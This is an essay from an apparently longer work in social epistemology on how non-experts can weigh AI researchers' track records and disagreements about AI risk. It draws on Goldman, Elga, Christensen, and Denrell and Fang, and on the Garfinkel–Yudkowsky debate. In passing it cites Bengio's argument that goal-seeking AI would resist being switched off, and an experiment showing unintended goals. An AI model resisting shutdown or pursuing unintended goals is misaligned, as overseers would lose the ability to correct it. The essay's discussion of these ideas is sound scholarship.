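Goldman argues that novices can judge an expert's track record even on questions they couldn't answer themselves, because they can check some of the answers later. His example is the statement that there will be a solar eclipse in Santa Fe, New Mexico, on 22 April 2130. In 2000 an ordinary person could only guess whether that was true, but anyone in Santa Fe on the day will be able to see. If an astronomer's predictions of this kind keep coming true, novices can infer that she has some special way of knowing, even if they have no idea what it is. They can then give some trust to the people she trains or vouches for.

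For AI risk, the contest between approaches to AI is the nearest equivalent to an eclipse, where laypeople can see for themselves whether the expert's prediction was right. In 1969 only a specialist could have had an informed opinion about whether many-layered networks would ever be very useful, but today anyone with a phone can talk to one.

But the paradigm contest is a much poorer test than predicting an eclipse. Goldman stresses that experts often pick the right answer from a huge number of possible ones, which makes luck an unlikely explanation. Doctors choose among tens of thousands of medicines, for example, and engineers work out how to land a spacecraft on the moon. The paradigm contest was one question with a handful of answers. If a hundred researchers had chosen between neural networks, symbols and probabilities by rolling a die, about 33 of them would now look insightful. So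 winning is modest evidence of a special way of knowing. Losing is also only modest evidence of lacking one, unless good judges nearly always won, in which case the evidence is stronger. The contest also tested views about capability, while a listener worried about AI risk wants to know about goals and control as well.

Experts could be tested better on those questions. An expert can predict what a trained system will do in unfamiliar conditions, and other people can then run the experiment. Anyone who predicted what the coin-collecting agent would do has made one correct prediction about unintended goals. LeCun's statement that people won't build machines they can't make safe is also a forecast, about what companies and governments will do, and events can partly check it. With enough predictions like these, an expert would have a record in Goldman's sense, though it would be about weaker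 systems than the ones people fear.

Backing the wrong approach also leaves one kind of expertise intact. Goldman distinguishes the main questions of a field from questions about the existing evidence and what leading researchers make of it. Someone who is largely wrong on the main questions is not an expert in Goldman's strong sense, but may still know the evidence and the arguments thoroughly. In 1988 Minsky was wrong about many-layered networks but knew the debate about them as well as almost anyone. A listener could reasonably have learned the arguments from him while ignoring his forecast.

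Levy doubts that novices can use track records at all in long-running disputes. He points out that you can tell that your new brake pads work, but not whether the mechanic was right that you needed them. The experts in these disputes also disagree about what counts as success. Levy thinks that if track records were easy to read, people would already have used them to settle these disputes. In his view, novices who apply Goldman's criteria are only extending their existing trust to new people.

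This fits the argument over Marcus rather well. To decide whether a language model that writes and runs programs vindicates scaling or hybrids, a listener would need a good deal of the expertise she lacks. Levy's conclusion seems too strong for Minsky and Papert's hunch that many-layered networks are sterile. Nobody still argues about that question, and a settled question can help a listener weigh people who now disagree about something else.

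In *Being Rational about Radical Environmentalism* (2025), Levy argues that listeners should be sensitive to unreliability, but he rejects any rule of heavily discounting whoever seems to be making excuses. His critics object that followers should stop trusting a cult leader who predicts the end of the world and explains the failure away when it doesn't come. But climate sceptics apply the rule Levy rejects when they accuse scientists of switching from "global warming" to "climate change" because of cold winters. Novices who think they have caught an expert in an excuse have usually misunderstood something. For instance, when Marcus counts today's systems as hybrids, it can sound like an excuse for a failed forecast. But he had already counted AlphaGo as a hybrid, and a listener who didn't know this would discount him unfairly.

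### When the experts are equals

A listener may weigh all this evidence and still find two experts equally credible. Hinton and LeCun come close to this case. They disagree about how dangerous AI is, but they backed the same approach to building it, so a rule that judges experts by the approach they backed can't favor one over the other.

Kelly (2006), in *The Epistemic Significance of Disagreement*, requires epistemic peers to be equally familiar with the relevant evidence and arguments, and equal in general virtues such as intelligence, thoughtfulness and freedom from bias. Elga (2006), in *Reflection and Disagreement*, uses a simpler test. You count a friend as your peer on a question if, before thinking it through, you expect that you would both be equally likely to be mistaken if you disagreed. This test easily extends to people you regard as better or worse judges than yourself, because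 you just change the odds.

Elga argues that peers should give each other's conclusions the same weight as their own. Suppose you and a friend watch a horse race, and you have no reason to think either of you judges races better. You are confident that horse A won, and your friend is equally confident that horse B did. If you were entitled to be 70% sure that you were the one who got it right, then after a hundred such disagreements you could expect to have been right in about seventy. You could then conclude that you were much the better judge, without once checking who won. Elga finds that absurd, and concludes that you should have been 50% sure all along.

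Kelly disagrees. In the 2006 paper he argues that a peer's dissent doesn't by itself make it unreasonable for someone who has examined the evidence thoroughly to keep her view. He developed the point in *Peer Disagreement and Higher Order Evidence*, and Christensen, in *Disagreement, Question-Begging and Epistemic Self-Criticism*, retells it with two characters called Right and Wrong. They have the same evidence, which supports a probability of 0.2 for some claim. Right says 0.2 and Wrong says 0.8. If they split the difference, both end up at 0.5, and it no longer seems to matter that Right had read the evidence correctly. The result is odder still if they start at 0.7 and 0.9, because both end up at 0.8, and each now has a peer who agrees with a figure that the evidence never supported.

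Christensen, who is on Elga's side of this debate, accepts that 0.8 is not a reasonable belief for that pair. He answers that by compromising they have responded properly to one piece of evidence, their disagreement, but that this can't repair their earlier mistake. He also thinks that an outsider who understands the original evidence, and then hears from both Right and Wrong, should end up below 0.5, because she has her own reading of the evidence, which points to 0.2, and one opinion on each side.

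The listener in the AI case is an outsider too, but she can't assess the evidence. Kelly may well be right that the evidence still counts, but the listener can't tell whether she is hearing from Right or from Wrong. She has only what the experts believe and what she can learn about their reliability. Bengio, by contrast, can go back to the technical arguments when he considers how much weight to give LeCun's view. So Kelly's reply limits premise 4 for experts, but hardly limits it for listeners like her, who need the premise most.

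### Fair and unfair reasons for a discount

If people could discount each other's judgment for any reason they liked, nobody would ever have to count an opponent as a peer. Christensen therefore defends a principle called Independence, which forbids you to rely on the reasoning behind your own view of a claim when you assess how far to trust someone who disagrees with you about it. This rules out the thought "She says AI is safe, but it isn't, so she's a bad judge and I can ignore her disagreement." Philosophers who favour keeping your view when a peer disagrees reject the principle, and others dispute its details. *Independence and New Ways to Remain Steadfast in the Face of Disagreement* (2016), for example, offers counterexamples to Christensen's wording and then defends a revised version.

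Backing the wrong approach to AI seems to be the kind of reason for trusting an expert less that Independence allows. The ImageNet result doesn't show whether AI will escape human control, so a listener can count Minsky and Papert's hunch as a mistake without using her own reasoning about risk.

Having backed the wrong approach to AI is a better reason to trust an expert less than many that people use, because both camps can see when a working machine refutes a claim about neural networks. Elga describes two friends, Ann and Beth, who disagree about abortion. Ann also thinks Beth is wrong about whether people have souls, the treatment of dying infants and the place of rights in ethics. Elga says Ann may trust Beth less on abortion because of these connected errors. But they are errors only in Ann's view, and Beth can trust Ann less for the same kind of reason.

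The bet is no longer independent evidence of an expert's judgment if the listener's own case about risk depends on it. Suppose she expects a catastrophe because she thinks scaling will soon produce superhuman machines, and she trusts Marcus less because he doubts that scaling is enough. That part of the bet is still in dispute, so she is using her own side of the argument to disqualify a critic of it.

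A good reason for discounting experts can also become unfair if a listener applies it selectively. Imagine ten experts, five worried about AI and five not, with two in each camp who backed the wrong approach to AI. As an illustration, suppose a listener halves the weight of anyone who made that mistake. If she does this for everyone, each camp has a total weight of 4 and the balance stays even. If she checks only the unworried experts, the worried camp has a weight of 5 against 4, or 56% of the total. Each discount rests on a real mistake, but she chose whom to check based on their opinions about AI risk, so her weights depend on the question in dispute. She might even conclude that worried experts have better records, which would repeat the error in Elga's horse race example.

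People can do this without meaning to. Critics read their opponents' old interviews more carefully than their allies', and they choose which mistakes count. A critic who wants to discount the doubters can count only bets on which approach to AI would work, while one who wants to discount the enthusiasts can count only forecasts that machines would replace some profession by a certain date.

An example from Christensen suggests a remedy. You and a friend work out your shares of a restaurant bill. You check yours repeatedly, on paper and with a calculator, and get $43 every time. Your friend, who seems to have been just as careful, gets $45. Christensen thinks you may stay confident, because something strange must have happened, and you can rule out more of the strange explanations for yourself than for her. For instance, you know that you aren't joking. This reasoning doesn't depend on the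 figure of $43, so you could have worked it out before you saw the bill. A listener can likewise decide which bets count, and how much, before she finds out what anyone thinks about AI risk. The LessWrong footnote meets this standard fairly well, since it gives less weight to both Pearl and Mitchell. The researchers who dismissed Russell as "GOFAI" meet it only if they would also have dismissed a symbolic researcher who called AI harmless.

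When an opponent seems to be wrong about everything, the repeated disagreement can be a fair reason to trust them less. Christensen shows this with an example about almanacs. Suppose 99% of almanacs are right 98% of the time, and the other 1%, from a careless publisher, are right 1% of the time. You have excellent reason to think yours is a good one. If a stranger's almanac contradicts it on one true-or-false question, you should be only about 60% sure that yours is right. If the two differ on seventeen questions in a row, the stranger almost certainly has one of the bad ones, and you can go back to trusting your own.

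This argument works because the seventeen questions are unrelated and because you had separate grounds for trusting your own almanac. Opinions about AI risk tend to go together, so seventeen disagreements may amount to one or two. And unless one camp has separate grounds for trusting its own judgment, each can use the same argument against the other.

### Fields that outsiders can't test

The eclipse worked as a test because people outside astronomy could check the answer. When they can't, Worsnip explains in *Deference to Experts*, the difficulty depends on what "expert" means. If it means someone with public standing as an authority, experts are easy to find but may not deserve trust. Defining an expert as someone who is reliably right removes that problem, but a listener then needs some other way of knowing what is true in order to identify one. The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen calls the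 worst cases cognitive islands, where only an expert can recognise an expert because outsiders have no test of their own and the field isn't connected to another field that has one. Someone who understands such a field poorly will tend to choose poor advisers, whose advice will make her more confident in her mistakes.

Outsiders can check some claims about AI risk. They can see what AI systems are able to do, and although they can't run experiments on unintended goals, they can understand the results of some, such as the coin experiment. But there is no test of whether people would keep control of machines much more capable than themselves. A listener who judges experts on that question by whether they backed the right approach to AI is using a test from another field, which can work only as far as good judgment in that field carries over to this one.

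Nathan Ballantyne's idea of epistemic trespassing is a reason to doubt that expertise in one field carries over far to another. In Levy's account, a trespasser is a genuine expert who relies on her own assessment to settle questions in a field where she lacks expertise. For example, a specialist in the evolution of viruses trespasses if she pronounces on whether the benefits of a lockdown exceed its costs. Ballantyne allows trespassers to defend themselves by showing that their skills transfer. Otherwise, Levy says, listeners should side with the experts in the field unless the field has a clearly bad record.

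AI researchers mostly study how to build and train machines, and Mitchell, LeCun and Bengio all go outside that field in their arguments about risk, whatever approach to AI they backed. Mitchell's point about resilient institutions belongs to politics and history, and LeCun's confidence about what people will build is a view about companies and governments. Bengio's argument about self-preservation is closer to AI research, but it concerns goal-seeking agents in general, and decades of work on neural networks don't obviously qualify anyone to make it.

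The charge has less force when the field is AI risk. Yampolskiy's comparison with a cement expert works because other people do know about emergency exits. Buildings have caught fire, and people have studied who got out. Nobody has studied an AI that took control from its makers. Safety researchers know the arguments better than most machine learning researchers do, and some have experimental results about present systems. Historians know how governments handled earlier dangers. None of them has a tested record on the whole question. A listener should go to the specialists first for the arguments and experiments, but she has no comparable reason to prefer their estimates of the probability of catastrophe.

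It is also hard for an outsider to tell which experts are trespassing on another field. Levy mentions a physicist who denies that people are causing climate change, but climate science depends heavily on physics, so even he isn't clearly a trespasser. AI risk draws on machine learning, security, economics and philosophy, so almost anyone who talks about it can claim expertise in some part of it and be accused of straying in the rest. The boundary between facts and values is clearer. Worsnip notes that an expert on how a virus spreads has no special authority on how to balance infection against loneliness or lost schooling. Similarly, a scientist who says that a 5% chance of disaster is worth taking is making a moral judgment, which her record as a forecaster doesn't support.

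### Replacing one's own view, or adding to it

Some philosophers think that this weighing is a mistake. Worsnip attributes to Michael Huemer, Linda Zagzebski and Thomas Grundmann the strong view that a layperson should set her own judgment aside and believe what the experts say. For Zagzebski, the expert's belief replaces the layperson's other reasons rather than adding to them.

The main argument for deferring to experts is about track records. Suppose an expert answers 90% of the yes-or-no questions in her field correctly, a novice answers 60% correctly, and their errors are independent. They will disagree on 42% of questions, made up of 36% where the expert is right and 6% where the novice is. So when they disagree, the expert is right six times out of seven, and the novice loses accuracy by backing himself unless he can tell when the expert is wrong. People tend to be overconfident about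 their ability to tell, so he may do better not to try.

On the rival view, an expert's word is one more piece of evidence, perhaps a very strong one, and the listener should believe what her total evidence supports. Jennifer Lackey objects to full deference because experts sometimes say absurd things. Elga makes the same point with a weather forecaster. He would believe her if she predicted snow, but not if she predicted that it would rain eggplants.

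Elga also shows how a listener can defer to an expert's judgment and still use what she knows herself. Suppose the forecaster gives rain a 5% chance, but you have been secretly seeding the clouds. You shouldn't adopt her 5%. Your probability should be the one that she would have if you told her. In symbols, if P′ is the forecaster's probability function and X is your extra information,

P(rain | the forecaster has P′) = P′(rain | X)

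Similarly, a bank employee who knows that her employer lets AI agents move money without approval has information that a machine learning professor may lack. If the professor is reassuring because he assumes nobody would allow this, she can still respect his judgment while being more worried than he is.

Full deference on AI risk fails for the more basic reason that the argument for it needs a figure like the 90%, and no expert has one for catastrophes that haven't happened. Mizrahi, in *Arguments from Expert Opinion and Persistent Bias*, goes further and denies that experts judging under uncertainty are much more likely than novices to be right, partly because they suffer from much the same biases. Even if he exaggerates, the case for full deference is strongest where experts have a measured record of success and agree with each other. Those conditions hold for the claim that a single-layer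 perceptron can't compute exclusive-or, but not for anyone's estimate of the probability of extinction.

When experts are split, Huemer advises laypeople to suspend judgment, because an amateur is unlikely to work out an answer that specialists can't. This is sensible advice about forming a firm belief, but suspending judgment about a danger doesn't mean treating it as negligible. Suppose one expert puts the chance of catastrophe at 10%, and another, whom the listener trusts equally, puts it at 0.1%. The simple average is about 5%, and the geometric mean is 1%. Either would be an alarming chance of collapse for a bridge. So a listener who can't choose between the experts still has a reason to take precautions, and would have to trust the reassuring expert far more than the other before that reason went away.

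### How much a good argument leaves for authority to do

Yudkowsky's equation makes a speaker's authority nearly irrelevant to a listener who understands the argument, and Goldman's account is similar. Goldman says a listener is directly justified when she can see that the premises are true and support the conclusion. If she can't see this, she can still be indirectly justified by inferring from the way an expert argues that the expert probably knows the subject, and only this kind of justification depends on the speaker.

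An argument can feel clear to someone who is in no position to judge it. Goldman notes that a novice usually doesn't know most of the objections to what she has just heard, or the replies to them, so she may find an argument with a hidden flaw as convincing as a good one. Worsnip adds that below a certain level of competence, consulting your own judgment is likely to make things worse, as when people try to work out the causes of climate change from raw data. Such a listener can't use Yudkowsky's equation, because she doesn't understand the argument well enough to judge it, and she must again rely on the person making it.

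Most listeners can check some steps of an argument but not others. One step in Bengio's argument about self-preservation is that a machine can't achieve most goals if somebody switches it off, which anyone can check by thinking about it. Another step is that the methods companies use will produce machines that pursue goals persistently enough for this to matter. A layperson has to take an expert's word for that, and an expert's record of being right or wrong about what neural networks learn is relevant to whose word to take. Mitchell's point about institutions requires less trust, because a listener can compare it with how governments dealt with earlier shocks.

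## What losing shows about a person's judgment

Premise 2 is that losing a paradigm bet is evidence of poorer judgment. But people with good judgment also lose some bets, so a loss counts against someone only if people with good judgment lost that particular bet less often than others did. Nobody has measured this for AI researchers, so the following example uses invented figures to show what a listener would need to know.

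### A worked example

In a hypothetical group of 100 AI experts, 50 are good judges and 50 are ordinary ones. Thirty of the good judges (60%) and 40 of the ordinary ones (80%) backed the wrong approach to AI. A listener who knows nothing else about an expert would put the chance that he is a good judge at 50%. If she learns that he backed the wrong approach, the chance falls to 43%, because 30 of the 70 experts who did so are good judges. If she learns that he backed the right one, it rises to 67%, because 20 of those 30 experts are good judges.

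She mainly wants to know how much to trust a warning about AI, so the example also needs figures for warnings. Suppose that if the risk is high, 60% of good judges and 60% of ordinary ones will warn about it. If the risk is low, 20% of good judges and 40% of ordinary ones will still warn about it. This assumes that people who are better at judging approaches to AI are also better at judging risk, which is discussed under premise 3.

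The listener can't tell which kind of judge she is hearing, so she averages the two false-alarm rates, weighted by how likely each kind is:

Loser: P(warning | low risk) = (3/7 × 0.2) + (4/7 × 0.4) = 0.314

Winner: P(warning | low risk) = (2/3 × 0.2) + (1/3 × 0.4) = 0.267

Dividing 0.6 by each of these gives the likelihood ratios. A loser's warning is 1.91 times as likely when the risk is high as when it is low, and a winner's is 2.25 times as likely.

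Finally, she combines the warning with what she believed before. Suppose she thought there was a 10% chance that the risk is high, or odds of 1 to 9. A loser's warning raises the odds to 1.91 to 9, a probability of 17.5%, while a winner's raises them to 2.25 to 9, a probability of 20%.

So the discount is small. The loser's warning still raises her estimate by three quarters, and warnings from two losers who reached their views independently would raise it to 29%, well above where one winner's warning would put it. Reassurance gets a similar discount. If every expert either warns or reassures, a loser's reassurance lowers her estimate from 10% to 6.1%, compared with 5.7% for a winner's.

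These results depend on the inputs, so the table below shows results for different inputs. The last two columns give the listener's estimate after one warning, always starting from 10%.

| Invented case | Good judges who lost | Ordinary judges who lost | Chance that a loser is a good judge | After a loser's warning | After a winner's warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The example above | 60% | 80% | 43% | 17.5% | 20.0% |
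| Nearly everyone lost | 90% | 95% | 49% | 18.0% | 20.0% |
| Few people lost | 5% | 20% | 20% | 15.6% | 18.6% |
| Good judges did far better | 20% | 80% | 20% | 15.6% | 21.7% |
| Only luck mattered | 70% | 70% | 50% | 18.2% | 18.2% |
| Good judges did worse | 80% | 60% | 57% | 18.9% | 16.7% |

None of the gaps is large, because even knowing an expert's type for certain wouldn't change much here. A warning from a known good judge would put the listener's estimate of the chance of high risk at 25%, and one from a known ordinary judge would put it at 14%. The discount is bigger when the two kinds of judge differ more in how well they judge risk. Suppose good judges warn 90% of the time when the risk is high and 10% when it is low, while ordinary judges warn half the time either way. With the original 60% and 80%, the estimate is then 18.5% after a loser's warning and 26.7% after a winner's.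 If the two kinds are equally good at judging risk, the gap disappears, whatever the bet showed about their judgment of approaches.

### When most of the field lost

In the second row of the table, learning that an expert lost lowers the listener's estimate that the expert is a good judge only from 50% to 49%. The drop has to be small when most experts lost. Suppose ninety of the hundred experts lost. Even if all ten winners were good judges, the other forty good judges would be among the losers, so a loser would still have a 40/90, or 44%, chance of being one. A loss that most of the field shared therefore can't be strong evidence of poor judgment, although a rare win can be strong evidence that someone's judgment is good.

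In the 2025 survey of AI researchers, for example, 76% doubted that scaling up current approaches would produce human-level general AI. Suppose these doubters count as having lost, which is disputable, and that half of all respondents were good judges. Even if everyone in the other 24% was a good judge, a doubter would still have a 34% chance of being one. The other 24% surely included some people who were merely enthusiastic, so a doubter's chance would be higher.

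So a listener can, without contradiction, give Hinton extra weight for standing by neural networks when few others did and give nearly the normal weight to someone who went along with the majority. The claim in the LessWrong footnote is only that Pearl and Mitchell deserve less weight than the pioneers. This arithmetic supports that claim, but it doesn't support giving either of them much less weight than an AI researcher who never made a bet.

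In the last row of the table, the good judges lost more often than the ordinary ones. That could happen if the evidence of the time pointed the wrong way and careful people followed it. In *Why are deep learning technologists so overconfident?*, the Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2022) mention the view that the field's limited interest in neural networks in the 1980s and 1990s was a prudent response to what people knew then. Someone who backed networks anyway might have had more foresight than his colleagues or cared less about evidence.

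### Why a correct long shot can be a bad sign

Denrell and Fang (2010) argue in *Predicting the Next Big Thing* that correctly predicting an extreme event can indicate poor forecasting ability. They derive this claim from a formal model and test it in two laboratory experiments and on professional economic forecasts.

The model relies on extreme outcomes being rare. A forecaster who takes all the available information into account knows this, so she seldom predicts one. As Fang explains in NYU Stern's *The Fallacy of the Perfect Crystal Ball*, forecasters who overreact to signals predict extremes much more often, so they are more likely to have called an extreme event that happened.

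An invented example shows how strong this effect can be. Two people forecast a quantity that averages zero and lies between −1 and 1 about two thirds of the time. Each gets a hint equal to the true value plus an error of the same typical size. Half of the variation in the hints is noise, so the best forecast is half the hint. The careful forecaster halves it, and the rash one uses the whole hint as the forecast. Over many rounds, the rash forecaster's average squared error is twice as large.

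Suppose an outcome above 2 counts as extreme, which happens about 2.3% of the time. The rash forecaster predicts 64% of these outcomes and the careful one only 6%. If the two kinds of forecaster are equally common, there is a 91% chance that someone who has just predicted an extreme outcome correctly is rash. Their false alarms would help tell them apart, because only 18% of the rash forecaster's extreme predictions come true, compared with 61% of the careful one's. But a listener who hears only about the correct prediction doesn't know about the false alarms.

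In *"Experts" Who Beat the Odds Are Probably Just Lucky*, Denrell (2013) told the Harvard Business Review that people in the laboratory whose wild bets succeeded were, on average, the worst predictors. He thinks personality explains much of this. The traits that lead someone to a successful unusual prediction, such as a taste for risk and nonconformity, usually lead to failed ones too.

Denrell and Fang used a Wall Street Journal survey that asked about fifty economists every six months to predict figures such as inflation and interest rates. They examined seven consecutive surveys, according to the radio programme Freakonomics. One analyst correctly predicted six extreme outcomes, more than anyone else, but had the worst overall accuracy. His forecasts missed by 41.5% on average, compared with 17.4% for the other analysts. Another economist, Sung Won Sohn, was the most accurate in the last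 survey, after he correctly predicted high inflation when the consensus was low. He credited a visit to a Californian jeans maker that couldn't keep up with demand for its $250 jeans. In the two previous surveys he had placed 43rd and 49th out of 55.

A reviewer at the investors' blog Daily Speculations objected that the data ran only from mid-2002 to mid-2005 and that Denrell and Fang had made up their own measure. They counted how often a forecaster's prediction was more than 20% away from the average prediction when the outcome was too. This measure had a correlation of 0.53 with the forecaster's average error. The reviewer says such a result would arise by chance, since people who make many outlying forecasts tend to have large errors. That describes the mechanism fairly but doesn't refute the study, because Denrell and Fang argue that the same habit produces both the hits and the errors.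 The short period is a better objection, since all fifty economists were predicting the same few years of the same economy. A correlation of 0.53 also accounts for only about 28% of the variation in error, so some of the people who called extreme outcomes must have been decent forecasters.

The way people choose which forecasts to discuss can mislead even when the forecasters are unbiased. In *Forecaster's Dilemma*, Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015) simulated a forecaster who makes perfect use of the available information and an "extremist" who adds 2.5 to each of the perfect forecasts. Over all outcomes, the perfect forecaster missed by 0.64 on average and the extremist by 2.51. Over only the highest 5% of outcomes, the extremist's average miss was smaller, at 1.16 against 1.35. Lerch and colleagues write that if people check forecasts only after a catastrophe, "always predicting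 calamity becomes a worthwhile strategy." To avoid this error, they propose grouping cases by what someone forecast instead of by what happened. For AI, that would mean asking how often the technologies a person called revolutionary turned out to be so, rather than who foresaw deep learning.

### Do these results apply to the pioneers?

Fang thinks the warning extends to people who foresaw a wildly successful new technology, so it could apply to those who backed neural networks early. It fits an enthusiast who kept predicting revolutions and was finally right about one, and someone who backed neural networks on a hunch, as Sohn did with the jeans.

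The study's finding applies less well to Hinton, Bengio and LeCun. An economist in the Wall Street Journal survey could make an outlying forecast in an afternoon and a different one six months later, whereas anyone who spent thirty years on neural networks gave up the chance to work on something else and saw new evidence every year. An inflation forecast more than 20% from the average also isn't very extreme, since it might be 3.1% when the average is 2.5%. So the study is little help in understanding how people come to hold a deeply unpopular view for decades.

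But persistence isn't enough to show good judgment. Lenat also worked on Cyc for decades, and every camp in AI has had stubborn people. If good and ordinary judges are equally likely to be stubborn, a listener can't use stubbornness to tell them apart. Someone who holds one view for thirty years has also made only one bet.

Lasting success can also mislead. In later work with Chengwei Liu, Denrell found that when early success makes later success more likely, the highest performers are not the most skilled, because extreme performance mostly shows how much early luck compounded. This applies to neural networks after 2012, when the ImageNet victory brought in money, students and fast computers. A rival approach might have done better with the same resources. But this effect doesn't explain how the pioneers kept going in the earlier lean years, when they had no such advantage.

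The reasons the pioneers gave are therefore better evidence of their judgment than how long they held out. The 1986 demonstration that backpropagation can train hidden units did not depend on luck with computer chips, and today's models still rely on backpropagation. Hinton's belief that networks would work because brains use them explains the networks' success less well. The pioneers also needed graphics chips made for video games and large collections of labelled photographs, and few people in 1986 foresaw that both would become available.

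Denrell contrasts a sprint, where the winner has to be highly skilled, with trading, where so much besides skill varies that unskilled people can get rich. The paradigm contest seems to be somewhere in between. Making neural networks learn at all took skill, but the timing of their win over rival approaches depended heavily on things the researchers didn't control. So the pioneers deserve more credit for being right about the method than for when it won.

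### What winning does to a judge

The worked example treats winning as a clue to how good someone's judgment already was, but winning can also change that judgment. Narayanan and Kapoor think this happened to deep learning researchers, who heard for decades that neural networks couldn't do certain things and then proved the sceptics wrong. When an outsider says that AI can't predict crime or how well someone will do in a job, these researchers tend to dismiss the claim as another uninformed objection they will soon overcome. They also retell the story of their unfair neglect so often that, in Narayanan and Kapoor's view, they have developed an us-versus-them mentality.

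Narayanan and Kapoor think the researchers are extrapolating from the wrong cases. Recognising a face is a problem of perception, with a right answer that the programmer can check. Predicting who will commit a crime depends on events that haven't happened yet and on circumstances that may not be in the data, so more data of the same kind may not help much. Success at recognising faces is therefore poor evidence about predicting crime. Researchers who saw that the critics of neural networks were wrong about perception may have learned to ignore critics in general.

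Narayanan and Kapoor's claim is best read as an informed impression, since they didn't measure how confident researchers were or whether winning had made them more confident. Researchers also have ordinary reasons to exaggerate, such as funding. Part of the essay has also held up poorly. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that deep learning worked well "in a limited set of domains and tasks", and they mocked the belief that artificial general intelligence was near. The progress that exceeded Marcus's forecast also makes the confidence of the people they criticised look more reasonable now than it did in 2022. That progress doesn't settle the separate question of whether AI can predict individual people's lives.

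Even so, a little overconfidence would be enough to cancel the winners' advantage in the worked example, where good judges warn 20% of the time when the risk is low. Suppose winning makes good judges overconfident, so that they warn 30% of the time when the risk is low. A winner's warning then raises the listener's estimate from 10% to only 16.7%, compared with 17.5% after a loser's warning. Overconfidence could as easily produce false reassurance, if researchers who have overcome every previous obstacle assume that they will also solve the problem of control. A listener who suspects that a winner is overconfident has a reason to adjust the winner's estimate to be less extreme, whether it is 50% or 0.01%.

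### The dispute over Yudkowsky's record

The fullest public argument about how a mixed record should affect trust in someone's views on AI risk concerns Eliezer Yudkowsky, who did much to develop the case for worrying about it. Ben Garfinkel published *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* in June 2022, after Yudkowsky had written as if human extinction were almost certain. Garfinkel put the chance of an existential catastrophe from misaligned AI this century at a low to middle single-digit percentage, which he called extremely high. He worried that newcomers were adopting Yudkowsky's far higher figure out of respect for him.

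Garfinkel considers two of his examples fairly clear-cut, both of them predictions by Yudkowsky that did not come true. In 1999, when he was about twenty, Yudkowsky expected transformative nanotechnology by 2010 and thought it would probably destroy humanity unless superintelligent AI came first. In 2001 he expected his own small team to build an AI that would surpass humans, probably around 2008 or 2010.

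The other examples are more disputable, as Garfinkel says. He objects to Yudkowsky's expectation in 2008 that a small team might suddenly build a superhuman AI with little computing power. He thinks that in the early 2010s the arguments for AI risk had too many gaps to support Yudkowsky's probability of doom of around 50%. He also thinks Yudkowsky relied too heavily on a mathematical argument about how rational agents behave. A reader who disagrees with Garfinkel about the arguments won't see these last two as mistakes. They are therefore poor grounds for trusting Yudkowsky less, because they use one side's view of AI risk to judge someone on the other side, which is the problem behind Christensen's principle of Independence.

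Garfinkel defended listing only Yudkowsky's bad predictions by saying that Yudkowsky often draws attention to his successful ones and is already highly respected. This is reasonable if readers already know about the successes, because the failures help complete the picture. But a reader who had never heard of Yudkowsky would get a distorted view of his record.

A list of an expert's failures is weak evidence about their judgment without the rest of their record. Suppose two experts each made thirty predictions, and one got twenty-four right and the other fifteen. A critic could pick five embarrassing failures from either record, and the two lists would look equally bad, because each shows only that the expert was wrong at least five times.

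Selection can also work in an expert's favour. The economist Steven Levitt told Freakonomics that his mother predicts a stock market crash every year. She was right twice in fifteen years and talks a lot about those two, so he has to remind her of the other thirteen. Levitt thinks most false predictions go unmentioned because nobody gains much by bringing them up. In AI, however, rival camps have good reason to collect each other's failures, so the public is likely to see two selections from a famous expert's record, hits chosen by admirers and misses chosen by critics. In a footnote, Garfinkel adds a miss by Yudkowsky's opponent in the 2008 debate, the economist Robin Hanson, who had praised Cyc.

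Garfinkel later conceded that his post had not done enough to support its main claim, that Yudkowsky's errors at least cancelled out his long study of the subject and his role in founding it. He had not really weighed the two sides. He also regretted not explaining where his examples came from. Some years earlier he had read old papers and mailing lists and formed the impression that a dramatic and overconfident belief had guided Yudkowsky at each stage of his career. He wrote down the examples that came to mind, realised he couldn't show they were representative, and so called them cherry-picked. He said on reflection he might drop the one about rational agents.

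But Garfinkel stood by the nanotechnology example. Some readers had compared it to a silly school essay that anyone might have written. He replied that few young people decide a technology will soon kill everyone and then found an organisation to prevent it. He added that the first person to take an idea seriously isn't always the best judge of whether it is true, since one way to be early is to be too confident. This point is close to Denrell and Fang's result, and it applies equally to the pioneers of deep learning.

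### Originality and reliable probabilities

Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, commented on the post that a mixed record is "the price of entry" in new fields, and that many people with cleaner records never had the early insights that lead to big claims. He agreed that Yudkowsky tends to be overconfident, but said that on large questions, deferring to someone is much more useful for deciding which ideas to take seriously than for settling on a probability.

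Ngo is right that silence protects a record. In the worked example, we can suppose that 60% of good judges bet publicly on an approach to AI, but only 30% of ordinary judges do, because the rest have no ideas of their own. If 60% of the good judges who bet and 80% of the ordinary ones lose, as before, a loser has a 60% chance of being a good judge. Someone who never bet has only a 36% chance, so the listener should trust the loser more. But if 30% of good judges and 60% of ordinary ones bet, because rash people speak up more readily, the chance is 27% for a loser and 64% for someone who never bet. Levitt points out that television rewards extreme predictions, which suggests that rash people do speak up more readily, at least in the media. In research, people usually need an idea before they can bet on one, so Ngo's version is more plausible there.

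Garfinkel replied that Ngo had conflated two questions, since someone can agree that Yudkowsky is an unusually original thinker and still deny that his probabilities deserve unusual weight. By 2022 the people in this debate already took AI risk seriously, but they disagreed about whether the chance of everyone dying soon was nearer 5% or 99%. Being first to raise a danger does little to show which estimate is right.

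Experts who backed the wrong approach to AI can still have useful ideas, even if they misjudged which approach would succeed. Newell and Simon's questions about reasoning remained useful after their claim that symbols were necessary failed, and Pearl's work on causes can help people notice what a language model may lack. Similarly, the inventors of training for many-layered networks had an enormously valuable idea, but they may be no better than others at estimating the chance of catastrophe.

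Ngo thought that exact probabilities seldom matter much, which another AI safety researcher, Rohin Shah, called "overly research-centric". Someone looking for new ideas can focus mostly on which arguments are promising, but a funder has to decide where the money goes. Shah gave the example of work to prevent pandemics that could wipe out humanity. If the chance that AI will kill everyone is 99.99%, a figure he had heard attributed to Yudkowsky, this work matters in only one case out of 10,000. If the chance is 50%, it matters in half of them, which makes the work 5,000 times as valuable. Another participant guessed that Yudkowsky's real figure was nearer 95%, but even then the work would be worth only a tenth as much as at 50%.

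Ngo answered with a calculation of his own. An organisation's work is valuable only if some of Yudkowsky's central claims are true. Yudkowsky gives them 90% and Ngo gives them 10%, a ninefold difference. But nobody was proposing to adopt either figure whole. Ngo would first correct Yudkowsky's overconfidence by halving his 90% to 45%, then give that figure 30% of the weight and his own the other 70%:

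(0.3 × 0.45) + (0.7 × 0.1) = 0.205

This is only about twice the 10% he would use if he ignored Yudkowsky, and Ngo thinks other uncertainties in grantmaking matter more than a factor of two.

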